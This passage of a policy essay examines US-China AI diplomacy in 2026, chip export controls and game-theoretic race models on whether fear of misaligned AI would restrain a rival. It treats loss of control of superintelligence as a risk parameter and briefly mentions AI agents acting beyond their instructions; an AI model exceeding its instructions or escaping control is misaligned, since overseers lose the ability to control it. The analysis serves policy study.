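Officials then tightened the rules on Chinese companies abroad. Guidance of May 31, 2026, confirmed that their foreign subsidiaries still needed licences for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The companies could still rent computing power in data centres they did not own. In November BIS (2026) issued a rule on such remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres need a licence to use advanced chips to provide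 "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, and exporters need one to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

The record supports the claim that Washington can reverse chip controls in law, but there is less evidence that it can reverse their effects. A Chinese official deciding whether to build a domestic chip industry would have seen American policy change direction at least twice in under two years, and might sensibly conclude that China shouldn't depend on either version of that policy.

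### The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments had held one round of official talks on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. The talks went badly partly because the two sides sent different kinds of people. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached, and says the Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed.

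When President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, the only commitment the two governments made on AI was to hold talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese Foreign Ministry's statement that the two leaders had agreed to this. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

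On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) notes that the Chinese state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

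It accepted within the week, when Xi visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which nearly match. Both governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, a channel for reporting incidents, and another exchange of views, "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed on the American term. Trump uses that term for AI in general, so it does not mean that the two governments plan to negotiate over superintelligence in the usual sense.

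These are the firmest commitments of the year. They oblige each side to attend a meeting and set up a means of communication, but not to report any particular incident, admit inspectors, or limit what it builds.

Bessent described a wider agenda on November 10. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before their release and how to keep humans in charge of them. A week later, the talks had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Whether the channel would be useful in an emergency depends on those details.

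Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, their third meeting that year. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, but that "we didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation and wouldn't allow it. Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). These statements added no commitments. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December and that a trade truce from their earlier meetings runs until January 10, 2027.

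By November, diplomacy had extended to incident alerts, one of the less demanding measures in the table, and had begun to address model testing. It had not extended to a verified limit on training. A government unsure of China's type would sensibly proceed in that order, but so would one that wanted good headlines and no limits on its companies.

### Can a hedge combine both mistakes?

Critics of hedging worry that combining chip controls with safety talks weakens both. Chip controls may convince Chinese leaders that American talk of safety is a trick, and Washington may be slow to enforce the controls because it wants to keep the talks going. Hedging might therefore frighten China if it is a security seeker and still leave it openings if it is greedy.

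There are signs of each problem. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The rule on remote access came out on November 16, the day Trump left for Asia, and took effect the day he met Xi. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), gives evidence of the other problem. Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024.

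The table shows when this matters by comparing three hypothetical hedges with firmness and restraint. It uses the baseline, in which firmness loses 20 against a security seeker and restraint loses 80 against a greedy state.

| Hedge | Loss if China is a security seeker | Loss if China is greedy | Expected loss at p = 0.20 | When it beats both firmness and restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each policy | 10 | 40 | 16 | Never |
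| The parts interfere | 16 | 60 | 24.8 | Never |
| The parts work together | 8 | 20 | 10.4 | When p is between about 0.12 and 0.38 |

At p = 0.20, doing half of each has the same expected loss of 16 as either pure policy, and at any other value of p one of the pure policies does better, so moderation is no advantage in itself. A hedge can beat both pure policies only if the shares it avoids of the two possible losses, 20 and 80, add up to more than 100 percent. The hedge in the last row avoids 60 percent of one and 75 percent of the other. A government is most likely to achieve this by choosing the measures that give the most protection while causing the least alarm.

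Defenders of hedging reply that two rivals can cooperate on a danger without trusting each other. Brundage and Werner point out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines while they competed everywhere else. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have kept up unofficial talks on AI and national security through several bad periods, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes their survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Sullivan describes the policy of the later Biden years in similar terms on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, though he helped run it and so is not a neutral judge. He says the aim was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to keep it from becoming a conflict.

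Former officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) add that talks are useful even if China is greedy, because Washington would learn about China's progress and weak points. Chinese negotiators would presumably learn the same about the United States.

Events in the autumn of 2026 give the reply some support. Xi met Trump at the airport two days after the new chip rule came out and spoke warmly of him the next day, and neither government cancelled the AI talks. But the talks had required little of either side. It is harder to say whether they could survive a chip dispute once the two sides were negotiating over something valuable, and experts disagree. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a split between those who think a safety dialogue requires Washington to keep or tighten its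 controls and those who think it requires looser ones.

The AI talks may also be hard to keep separate from trade if the same negotiators handle both, because they can easily concede on one to gain on the other. Fudan University researchers noted after the May summit that trade negotiators were coordinating the discussion of AI, and expected it to lean towards export controls. Kimmel says that unrelated disputes have derailed earlier talks on AI safety.

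Measures that have little downside whichever type China is can probably continue whatever happens to the chip rules. Washington can still guard its model weights, test its companies' models and answer a hotline. A verified limit on training is more difficult. Chip controls could help to enforce it, because a country with fewer advanced chips would find it harder to hide a giant training run. But Beijing would probably want looser controls as part of any deal, and Washington would then have to decide whether the limit was worth loosening controls that make cheating harder.

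## Would a greedy rival also hold back for fear of misaligned AI?

Even a greedy China might not want to cheat, which would make inspectors less important. A government that hopes to dominate the world gains nothing from a superintelligence that takes control from everyone. A rival's type should therefore include both what the state wants and how dangerous it thinks misaligned AI is.

### Four kinds of rival

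Fear of misalignment changes the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes gave security seekers and greedy states. If any race carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI, and a fearful state counts this disaster as a loss of 15, that state subtracts 1.5 from every outcome in which somebody races. An unworried state keeps the original payoffs. The last column of the table applies the break-even rule from the rival's point of view.

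| Rival | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It alone holds back | It holds back if it thinks the chance of an American race is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful security seeker | 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 0.71 |
| Unworried security seeker | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Fearful greedy state | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 0.33 |
| Unworried greedy state | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Never holds back |

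Fear of misaligned AI turns the greedy state's prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Its payoff would be 0.5 for exploiting American restraint and 1 for matching it, so it would keep an agreement as long as it was fairly sure that Washington was keeping it too, but it would need more reassurance than a security seeker. If it rated the harm from losing control of AI at 30 instead of 15, it would hold back whenever it put the chance of American cheating below 0.67, and would be easier to restrain than a security seeker that saw no danger from misaligned AI.

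China could race even if it wants only security, and it could keep to a lasting agreement even if it is greedy. Because p is the probability that China would take advantage of restraint, someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China is greedy, but that fear of misaligned AI would lead half of all greedy governments to hold back, should put p at 0.20. Beijing's private estimate of the danger is hard to judge from outside, and a greedy government that didn't believe in the danger would have good reason to claim that it did.

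### How much fear would be enough?

A 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simple formula. Suppose one side is pausing. The other side gets 0 if it pauses too. If it builds superintelligence, it gains V with probability 1 − r, where r is the risk of losing control, and it loses D with probability r. Building is worthwhile only if (1 − r) × V is greater than r × D, which means that

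r < V / (V + D).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state should keep to a mutual pause whenever the risk of losing control is above 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

Greed raises V, the value a state places on winning. Suppose D, the loss from a misaligned AI disaster, is 1000. A security seeker that valued winning at 50 would keep to the pause if it put the risk of disaster above about 5 percent, while a greedy state that valued winning at 250 would do so only if it put the risk above 20 percent. So a greedy state can be afraid of superintelligence, but not enough to keep to the pause.

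The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because a state whose rival is pausing is not about to lose. The belief that a Chinese victory would be terrible therefore gives Washington no reason to break a pause that China is keeping. It does give Washington a reason to worry about whether China is keeping the pause, so it belongs in T.

One reader of the post objected that leaders may value the prize differently than their countries would. For an ageing ruler, superintelligence might mean living almost indefinitely, which would make V very large. The post's author replied that hardly anyone in government is thinking about this yet. The reader expected officials to start at about the same time as they start taking extinction seriously, so their fear of extinction would grow along with the temptation to race.

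*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, presents a similar model with a different emphasis. Two countries each choose cautious or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

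A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. When c is below 24, both countries race even though mutual caution would be better for both. When c is above 24, mutual caution is stable, but so is a mutual race, because a country whose rival is accelerating loses c whatever it does. If losing control would mean a loss of 1000, c reaches 24 when acceleration adds 2.4 percentage points to the risk.

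Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Suppose c is 33, so that fear counts for 9 more than the gain from accelerating. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution survives only if a country that accelerates alone earns less than 1 extra per round. If the chance is 50 percent, caution survives extra earnings of up to 9. Immediate profits may therefore outweigh fear of a distant disaster, and that fear should count for more as AGI gets closer. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. While AGI remains unlikely, that threat is enough to sustain caution as long as mutual caution earns more per round than mutual acceleration.

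This model covers only two of the possible pairs of rivals, because both countries in it assess the danger in the same way. It leaves out a fearful United States facing an unworried China, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that different perceptions would change what each country does. They also think fear can support an agreement only if it is common knowledge. A greedy government that feared misaligned AI but thought Washington did not would expect the United States to race, and would race too.

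Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a later RAND paper, models sabotage instead of speed. In the model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike makes the outcome worse. Cooperation can emerge only when Root adds shared dangers that accumulate over time, including misalignment.

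### Pausing together and pausing alone

A state that would pause alongside its rival might not pause alone. Roussel and colleagues calculate how much more a state must fear catastrophe to pause alone. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and of a safe loss at 1 minus the *winner's advantage*, which is how much worse off a state is if its rival gets safe superintelligence first. A winner's advantage of 1 means the loser gets nothing. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, on the same scale. A state that pauses in this model keeps working at full safety, so it can still win, but more slowly. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

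If two evenly matched states both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5 when the winner's advantage is 1. If one races while the other pauses, and there is little uncertainty about how capability turns into victory (0.1 on the model's scale), the racer's chance of winning rises to about 82 percent. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C), where C is how bad losing control looks relative to how good a safe win looks. This is less than 0.5, making a mutual pause stable, only if C is above about 1.6.

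If the rival is already racing, a state that pauses cuts its own chance of winning from 50 percent to 18. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 percent to about 12, because the rival will probably win and bring its own 15 percent risk. Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9.

Between 1.6 and 8.9, the two states are in a trust dilemma, which Roussel and colleagues call the Trust world. Both states race below that range (Preemption), and each pauses whatever the other does above it (Safe Harmony). Their fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. The table applies their formulas to a leader that would win 88 percent of the time if both sides behaved alike.

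| A state pauses | Evenly matched states | The leader | The laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| if its rival pauses | C above 1.6 | At any C | C above 3.6 |
| even if its rival races | C above 8.9 | C above 1.4 | C above 16.4 |

When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. It takes more than twice as much fear of misaligned AI to make the laggard pause as to make the leader pause, because cutting corners is the laggard's best chance of winning.

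In this model, a greedier rival has a lower C, which is the harm from losing control of AI divided by the value of winning safely. Suppose three evenly matched rivals all count losing control as a loss of 1000. A rival that values a safe win at 100 has a C of 10 and would pause even if the United States raced. One that values it at 500 has a C of 2 and would pause only if the United States did. One that values it at 1000 has a C of 1 and would race in either case.

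The thresholds depend heavily on the other settings. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting helps less when luck matters more. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the winner's payoff, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. In all of these cases, it takes much more fear to pause alone than to pause together.

Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective fact that is the same for both states, and suggest that future work study cases where the states' beliefs about it differ. Their evidence that fear of losing control is growing is mostly open letters from researchers, American opinion polls, and British and American policy. A greedy government that ignored its own public could remain unworried despite these developments.

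### When fear makes a state race harder

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, the size of the shared catastrophe has no effect on whether a state deploys AGI. This is the most direct challenge to the hope that fear will restrain a greedy rival.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deploying it uses resources worth 10, there is an 80 percent chance that it is safe, and a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 for each side. A state that deploys first can expect 80 − 200 − 10 = −130. If it waits and the rival deploys, it can expect −200, so it deploys even though it expects a disastrous result. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000, the figures would be −1,930 and −2,000, and deploying would still be better by 70. Each side faces the same risk of catastrophe whoever deploys,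 so the risk cancels out when the state compares its options. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for situations in which states rationally deploy at an expected loss, and shows that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that doesn't launch its missiles can expect to survive, whereas a state that doesn't deploy AGI can still be destroyed by its rival's mistake.

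The argument depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If waiting leaves some chance that nobody deploys, an outcome worth 0, then with the catastrophe at 1000 the state should wait as long as it thinks the rival is less than 65 percent likely to deploy (130 divided by 200). With the catastrophe at 10,000, it should wait unless it is more than 96.5 percent sure. Fear therefore affects a state's choice only if the state is unsure what its rival will do, and then the effect is large. Tan accepts that a large enough shared risk can support cooperation before a race begins, as in RAND's model, but treats the rival's acceleration as given once the race has begun.

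Fear of misaligned AI can even push a state to race. Tan adds a "saviour premium" for a state that thinks its own precautions are better than its rival's. The premium is the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. If a government believes its own AGI has an 85 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 percent, and a catastrophe would do 1000 units of harm, deploying first is worth an extra 0.05 × 1000 = 50. If the harm is 10,000, it is worth an extra 500. So a greedy China that thought American companies reckless would race harder the more it feared misaligned AI. Aschenbrenner and Amodei make the same argument about Chinese projects. Both governments could believe their own AI was safer, but at least one would be wrong.

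Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the damage, but no court could collect from a superpower. The other is for the winner to share the prize. In Tan's model, a loser who receives close to half of it has little reason to deploy first. A greedy state would be reluctant to promise half of its winnings, but it might welcome such an offer from its rival if it expected to lose.

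### Rivals that are a little behind

States in these models mostly choose between speed and caution without being able to learn more first. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states can, in each period, deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. Winning is worth 0, a disaster costs each state 1, and losing costs e, which is always less than 1. Stafford and colleagues call e the *enmity* between the states. It would be high for a state that expected a greedy winner to dominate it, and for a greedy state that couldn't bear to give up its ambitions.

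Every state in this model would therefore rather lose than cause a disaster, yet a laggard still gambles if enmity is high and its inferior technology has a decent chance of working. Otherwise it waits unless it catches up. Catching up makes a laggard that would have gambled more careful, because it can now get the same performance from a version it understands better and can hope to win safely later. So a close race can be safer than one in which a capable laggard has little hope of winning safely.

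Roussel and colleagues found that the pressure for both sides to race is greatest when states are nearly level. Their result differs from that of Stafford and colleagues partly because states in the Roussel model choose only once, so an evenly matched state has a single chance to pull ahead. In the Stafford model, it gets later, safer chances. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether a government expects more time to improve its understanding before somebody wins the race.

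If Stafford and colleagues are right, chip controls could leave China in the most dangerous position, too far behind to win safely but close enough to gamble. A much larger gap might persuade it to give up, and a smaller one might make it less inclined to gamble. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model to decide how large the gap between great powers should be, and think that reducing enmity may work better. In the model, higher enmity never lowers the risk of disaster.

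Making AI safer can also remove the fear that was holding a rival back. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is behind. If each deployment of a state's most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, neither state deploys while the gap lasts. Between about 17 and 20 percent, only the laggard waits. Below about 17 percent, both deploy at full power. Cutting the risk from 21 percent to 16 could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once both states are deploying at full power, further safety improvements help. Sharing partial progress on alignment might therefore be safer with a rival that would race anyway than with one restrained by fear.

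Knowing more about a rival's progress can also have mixed effects. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close. Openness about capabilities lowers the risk on balance unless a small lead is nearly decisive. Many advocates of racing believe a small lead in superintelligence would be decisive, so the race to build it may be the exception.

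### Misalignment in the break-even rule

Misalignment also changes how much each mistake would harm the United States. In the baseline, H is 20, T is 80 and the break-even probability is 0.20. Suppose losing control is a loss of 1000, so each percentage point of risk adds an expected loss of 10.

If hostility toward a security seeker starts a race that adds 10 points of risk, H rises from 20 to 120. T could rise or fall. A greedy rival that fears misalignment might use an unchallenged lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner wants Washington to do with an American lead, and there would be fewer projects that could go wrong. If trusting such a rival lowers the risk by 3 points, T falls from 80 to 50. A greedy rival that doesn't fear misalignment might skimp on safety to get ahead. If trusting it raises the risk by 10 points, T rises to 180.

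| Effect of hostility toward a security seeker | Effect of trust in a greedy rival | H | T | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in risk | No change in risk | 20 | 80 | 0.20 |
| Adds 10 points | Lowers risk by 3 points | 120 | 50 | 0.71 |
| Adds 10 points | Raises risk by 10 points | 120 | 180 | 0.40 |
| No change in risk | Raises risk by 10 points | 20 | 180 | 0.10 |
| Adds 10 points | Lowers risk by 8 points | 120 | 0 | Restraint is never worse |

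The second row roughly matches a greedy state that fears misaligned AI, and the third roughly matches one that doesn't. An official who thought the two equally likely would use the average T of 115, which gives a break-even probability of 0.51. With a p of 0.45, that official would choose restraint, but would choose firmness if certain that a greedy China would be unworried about misaligned AI.

Taking misalignment seriously doesn't always favour restraint. The fourth row describes people who expect a careless China to lose control of AI but see no extra danger in an American race. Their break-even probability is half the baseline. They have to believe that racing would not make American developers careless, or that a security-seeking China would not race in response.

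In the last row, the safety gained by trusting a greedy rival fully offsets the power lost to it. If trust lowered the risk by more than 8 points, restraint would be better against either type, and Washington would not need to know which one it faced. That is a demanding condition, because an American project would have to add 8 points of risk even with a greedy China racing ahead. The 8-point threshold also depends on the assumption that losing control is 12.5 times as bad as what the United States would lose by trusting a greedy China. If it were only 5 times as bad, trust would have to lower the risk by 20 points.

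How states rank conquest against extinction is uncertain, and modellers often avoid the question. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats disempowerment by a rival as just as bad as nuclear war or a takeover by misaligned AI, but concedes that states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs. It adds that this preference could make breaking an agreement more tempting when the risk of doom is low, since a state that raced and lost would suffer less. The same preference also makes being cheated less harmful, which lowers T.

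### How large is the danger?

Nobody can measure the chance that people will lose control of superintelligence, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds of AI killing off humanity. Some estimates also cover only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control that leaves people alive.

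The largest survey of AI researchers that asked for probabilities dates from the autumn of 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered one question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 percent, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent. The survey worded the question in four ways, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median of 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. People at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a median of about 50 percent before it started, but they had chosen to attend.

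Researchers look less worried in other surveys. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control, while 11 percent named malicious use. These results are compatible with the 5 percent median, because a researcher can think there is a one in twenty chance of catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But they suggest that most researchers would not bring up misaligned AI if their governments asked them about AI.

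Two expert panels in 2026 gave estimates of AI risk that are hard to reconcile. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, surveyed from May 19 to June 10, gave at most a one in four chance of any AI-driven event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2031. The first panel was far more pessimistic, even allowing for overlap among the 18 risks. The difference may come from how the questions were worded, so there is reason to treat any single figure cautiously.

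The same forecasters also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if progress is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists said that speed raises the danger because it leaves less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before anything so large happened. Tan, by contrast, predicts that such warning shots will not slow a winner-take-all race.

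The attacks by OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei were an early warning of this kind. Such incidents show that developers cannot always keep today's agents within their instructions. They are much weaker evidence about whether people could regain control of a superintelligence, because developers have been able to stop today's agents. They could still affect governments greatly, since a state's behaviour depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is.

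The 8-point gap between the forecasters' 2 percent and 10 percent is a rough check on the 10 points that hostility added in the table. The gap may overstate the danger of a race, because competition with China would explain only part of the difference between slow and rapid progress, and because the forecasts include deliberate misuse. It may also understate the danger, because the forecasts exclude takeovers that leave most people alive. The next table shows the effect of adding fewer points.

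| Risk that hostility adds | H | Break-even if trust lowers risk by 3 points (T = 50) | Break-even if trust raises risk by 10 points (T = 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 100 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 4 points | 60 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 1 point | 30 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The case for restraint holds even at a fairly low estimate of the danger if a greedy China would be careful with superintelligence. If it would be careless, a race has to add about 2.5 points of risk just to return the break-even probability to the baseline of 0.20.

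## Would a fast takeoff leave time to correct a mistake?

The break-even rule treats p as a guess that a government makes once, but governments watch their rivals and change their minds. With AI, the time they have to do this depends on how fast takeoff is. A government that has misjudged China can find out and change its policy if it has ten years, but if it has only ten months it may find out too late.

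### Testing a rival with small bargains

Suppose an American official thinks China is as likely to be greedy as not, so p is 0.5. The official also thinks that a needless race would make AI more dangerous and that a greedy China would be careless with it. With the figures used earlier for that view, H is 120, T is 180 and the break-even probability is 0.40, so the official should favour firmness. But Washington could first offer China a small bargain, such as letting inspectors visit one data centre on each side, and see whether China keeps it.

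Suppose, for illustration, that a security seeker always keeps a small bargain and a greedy China keeps it 60 percent of the time. Out of 100 possible Chinas, 50 of each type, all 50 security seekers and 30 of the greedy ones would keep the bargain. If China keeps it, the probability that it is greedy, p, falls from 0.5 to 30/80, or 0.375. That is below 0.40, so a single kept bargain would change the policy. A broken bargain would raise p to 1, because only greedy states break bargains in this example.

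If a greedy China would keep the bargain 90 percent of the time, Washington learns much less from each one.

| Bargains kept | p if a greedy China keeps each one 60% of the time | p if it keeps each one 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.448 |
| 3 | 0.178 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.115 | 0.396 |

Washington now needs to see China keep four bargains to get below 0.40. It learns less from bargains that are easier to keep, and governments usually sign easy ones first. Harder bargains reveal more but do more damage if China breaks them, a trade-off Kydd found in choosing the stakes of a first round.

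Diplomacy is also slow, as the delays over the AI incident channel show. If each bargain took six months to negotiate, carry out and check, four in a row would take two years. In a takeoff lasting a few months, Washington would have to act on whatever estimate of China's intentions it had at the start.

All this assumes that Washington can tell whether China has kept a bargain. Suppose it notices every real violation but also mistakes 5 percent of kept bargains for violations. If a greedy China keeps 90 percent of its bargains, one apparent violation raises p from 0.50 to 0.74. Washington would then need to see 14 clean bargains in a row to get p below 0.40, with about an even chance of another false alarm along the way.

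Acemoglu and Wolitzky study such errors in repeated encounters between two states. They distinguish misperception (seeing the other side's action wrongly) from misunderstanding (not knowing what the other side saw). A state that has kept its word may not realise that its rival thinks otherwise, and so may take the rival's response for unprovoked hostility. One error can start a long conflict, and sometimes a permanent one. Kydd had concluded from a model with a single encounter that spirals between two security seekers should be a small share of all conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that over many rounds such spirals can be common even when errors are very rare. This could happen if conflicts last long enough to offset the rarity of errors. For example, if an error occurs once in 100 rounds of peace and starts a conflict of 100 rounds, the states spend half their time in conflict.

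They give Taiwan as a current example. At a security conference in 2022, the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that American policy on Taiwan had not changed but that China's seemed to have. The Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, blamed supporters of Taiwanese independence and "outside forces" for trying to change the status quo. Each thought his side was keeping the existing bargain. Vague AI agreements would invite the same dispute.

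A long takeoff would therefore give the two governments more chances to misread each other as well as more chances to learn. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Sarah Kreps places the greatest danger in a long period before AGI when nobody knows how far the others have got. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might therefore be more stable. Brundage argues in the same volume that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency as much as speed, and the volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely. If the race were fast and secret, the two sides would be unsure of each other's progress and have little time to correct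 a mistake.

### Saving the betrayal for last

A patient greedy state might keep every small bargain. Suppose breaking one now would gain it 5 but end all cooperation, while breaking a later agreement on superintelligence would gain it 100. It should keep the small bargains if it thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance of reaching the later agreement. In that case, the greedy China in the table always keeps its bargains, and p stays at 0.50 however many it keeps.

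The *last-round problem* arises when two players know when their game will end. In the last round, neither has future cooperation to protect, so a self-interested player cheats. If both expect that, cooperating in the round before brings no later reward, and cooperation can unravel back to the first round. An uncertain ending helps, because a player who cheats may lose the benefits of cooperation in later rounds.

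RAND models the period before AGI arrives as a series of rounds in which players make repeated choices. Superintelligence could be the last round, because a state with a decisive advantage would no longer need anyone's cooperation. If each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, the players can expect about ten rounds, and if the chance is 50 percent, they can expect two. A faster takeoff therefore weakens the threat to end future cooperation, because fewer rounds are likely to remain.

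Raising a shared limit on AI training in small steps would reduce the temptation to cheat. If the two countries raised it in twenty steps, and cheating on any one step were worth 5, a patient greedy state could never gain 100 by cheating once. It might still cheat on the final step, but Washington would lose far less.

Whether the gains from superintelligence can be divided into steps depends on how it arrives. Michael Mazarr of RAND expects it to come through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). If so, China would have to reveal its intentions many times before it could dominate anyone. In a fast takeoff, most of the gains would come in one step, and a decade of good behaviour beforehand would be weak evidence of what China would do at that point.

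Small bargains can still expose a greedy government that is impatient or badly organised, and they teach both sides how to carry out larger ones. Beijing also has reason to ask whether Washington would keep an agreement once American companies got close to superintelligence.

### What speed does to each loss

Mistaken trust and needless hostility are both harder to correct in a fast takeoff. If takeoff is slow, a government that discovers the other side has cheated can resume its own work and recover most of what it lost, but in a fast takeoff the loss may be permanent. Needless hostility also does less harm in a slow takeoff, because tensions can ease, new leaders can try again, and safety researchers can catch up. In a fast one, two governments on bad terms at the start will probably still be on bad terms at the end, and their developers will have rushed throughout.

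The break-even probability falls only if T grows by a larger factor than H. That depends mostly on the winner's advantage.

Suppose again that losing control of AI is a loss of 1000, so each percentage point of risk adds an expected loss of 10. Needless hostility causes an ordinary loss of 20. It also adds 1 point of risk in a slow takeoff, which makes H 30, and 8 points in a fast one, which makes H 100. Misplaced trust also causes an ordinary loss of 20, plus 10 percent of the winner's advantage in a slow takeoff and 80 percent in a fast one, because a lost lead is much more likely to be permanent if takeoff is fast.

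| Winner's advantage | T if slow | Break-even if slow | T if fast | Break-even if fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 0.55 | 60 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 60 | 0.33 | 340 | 0.23 |
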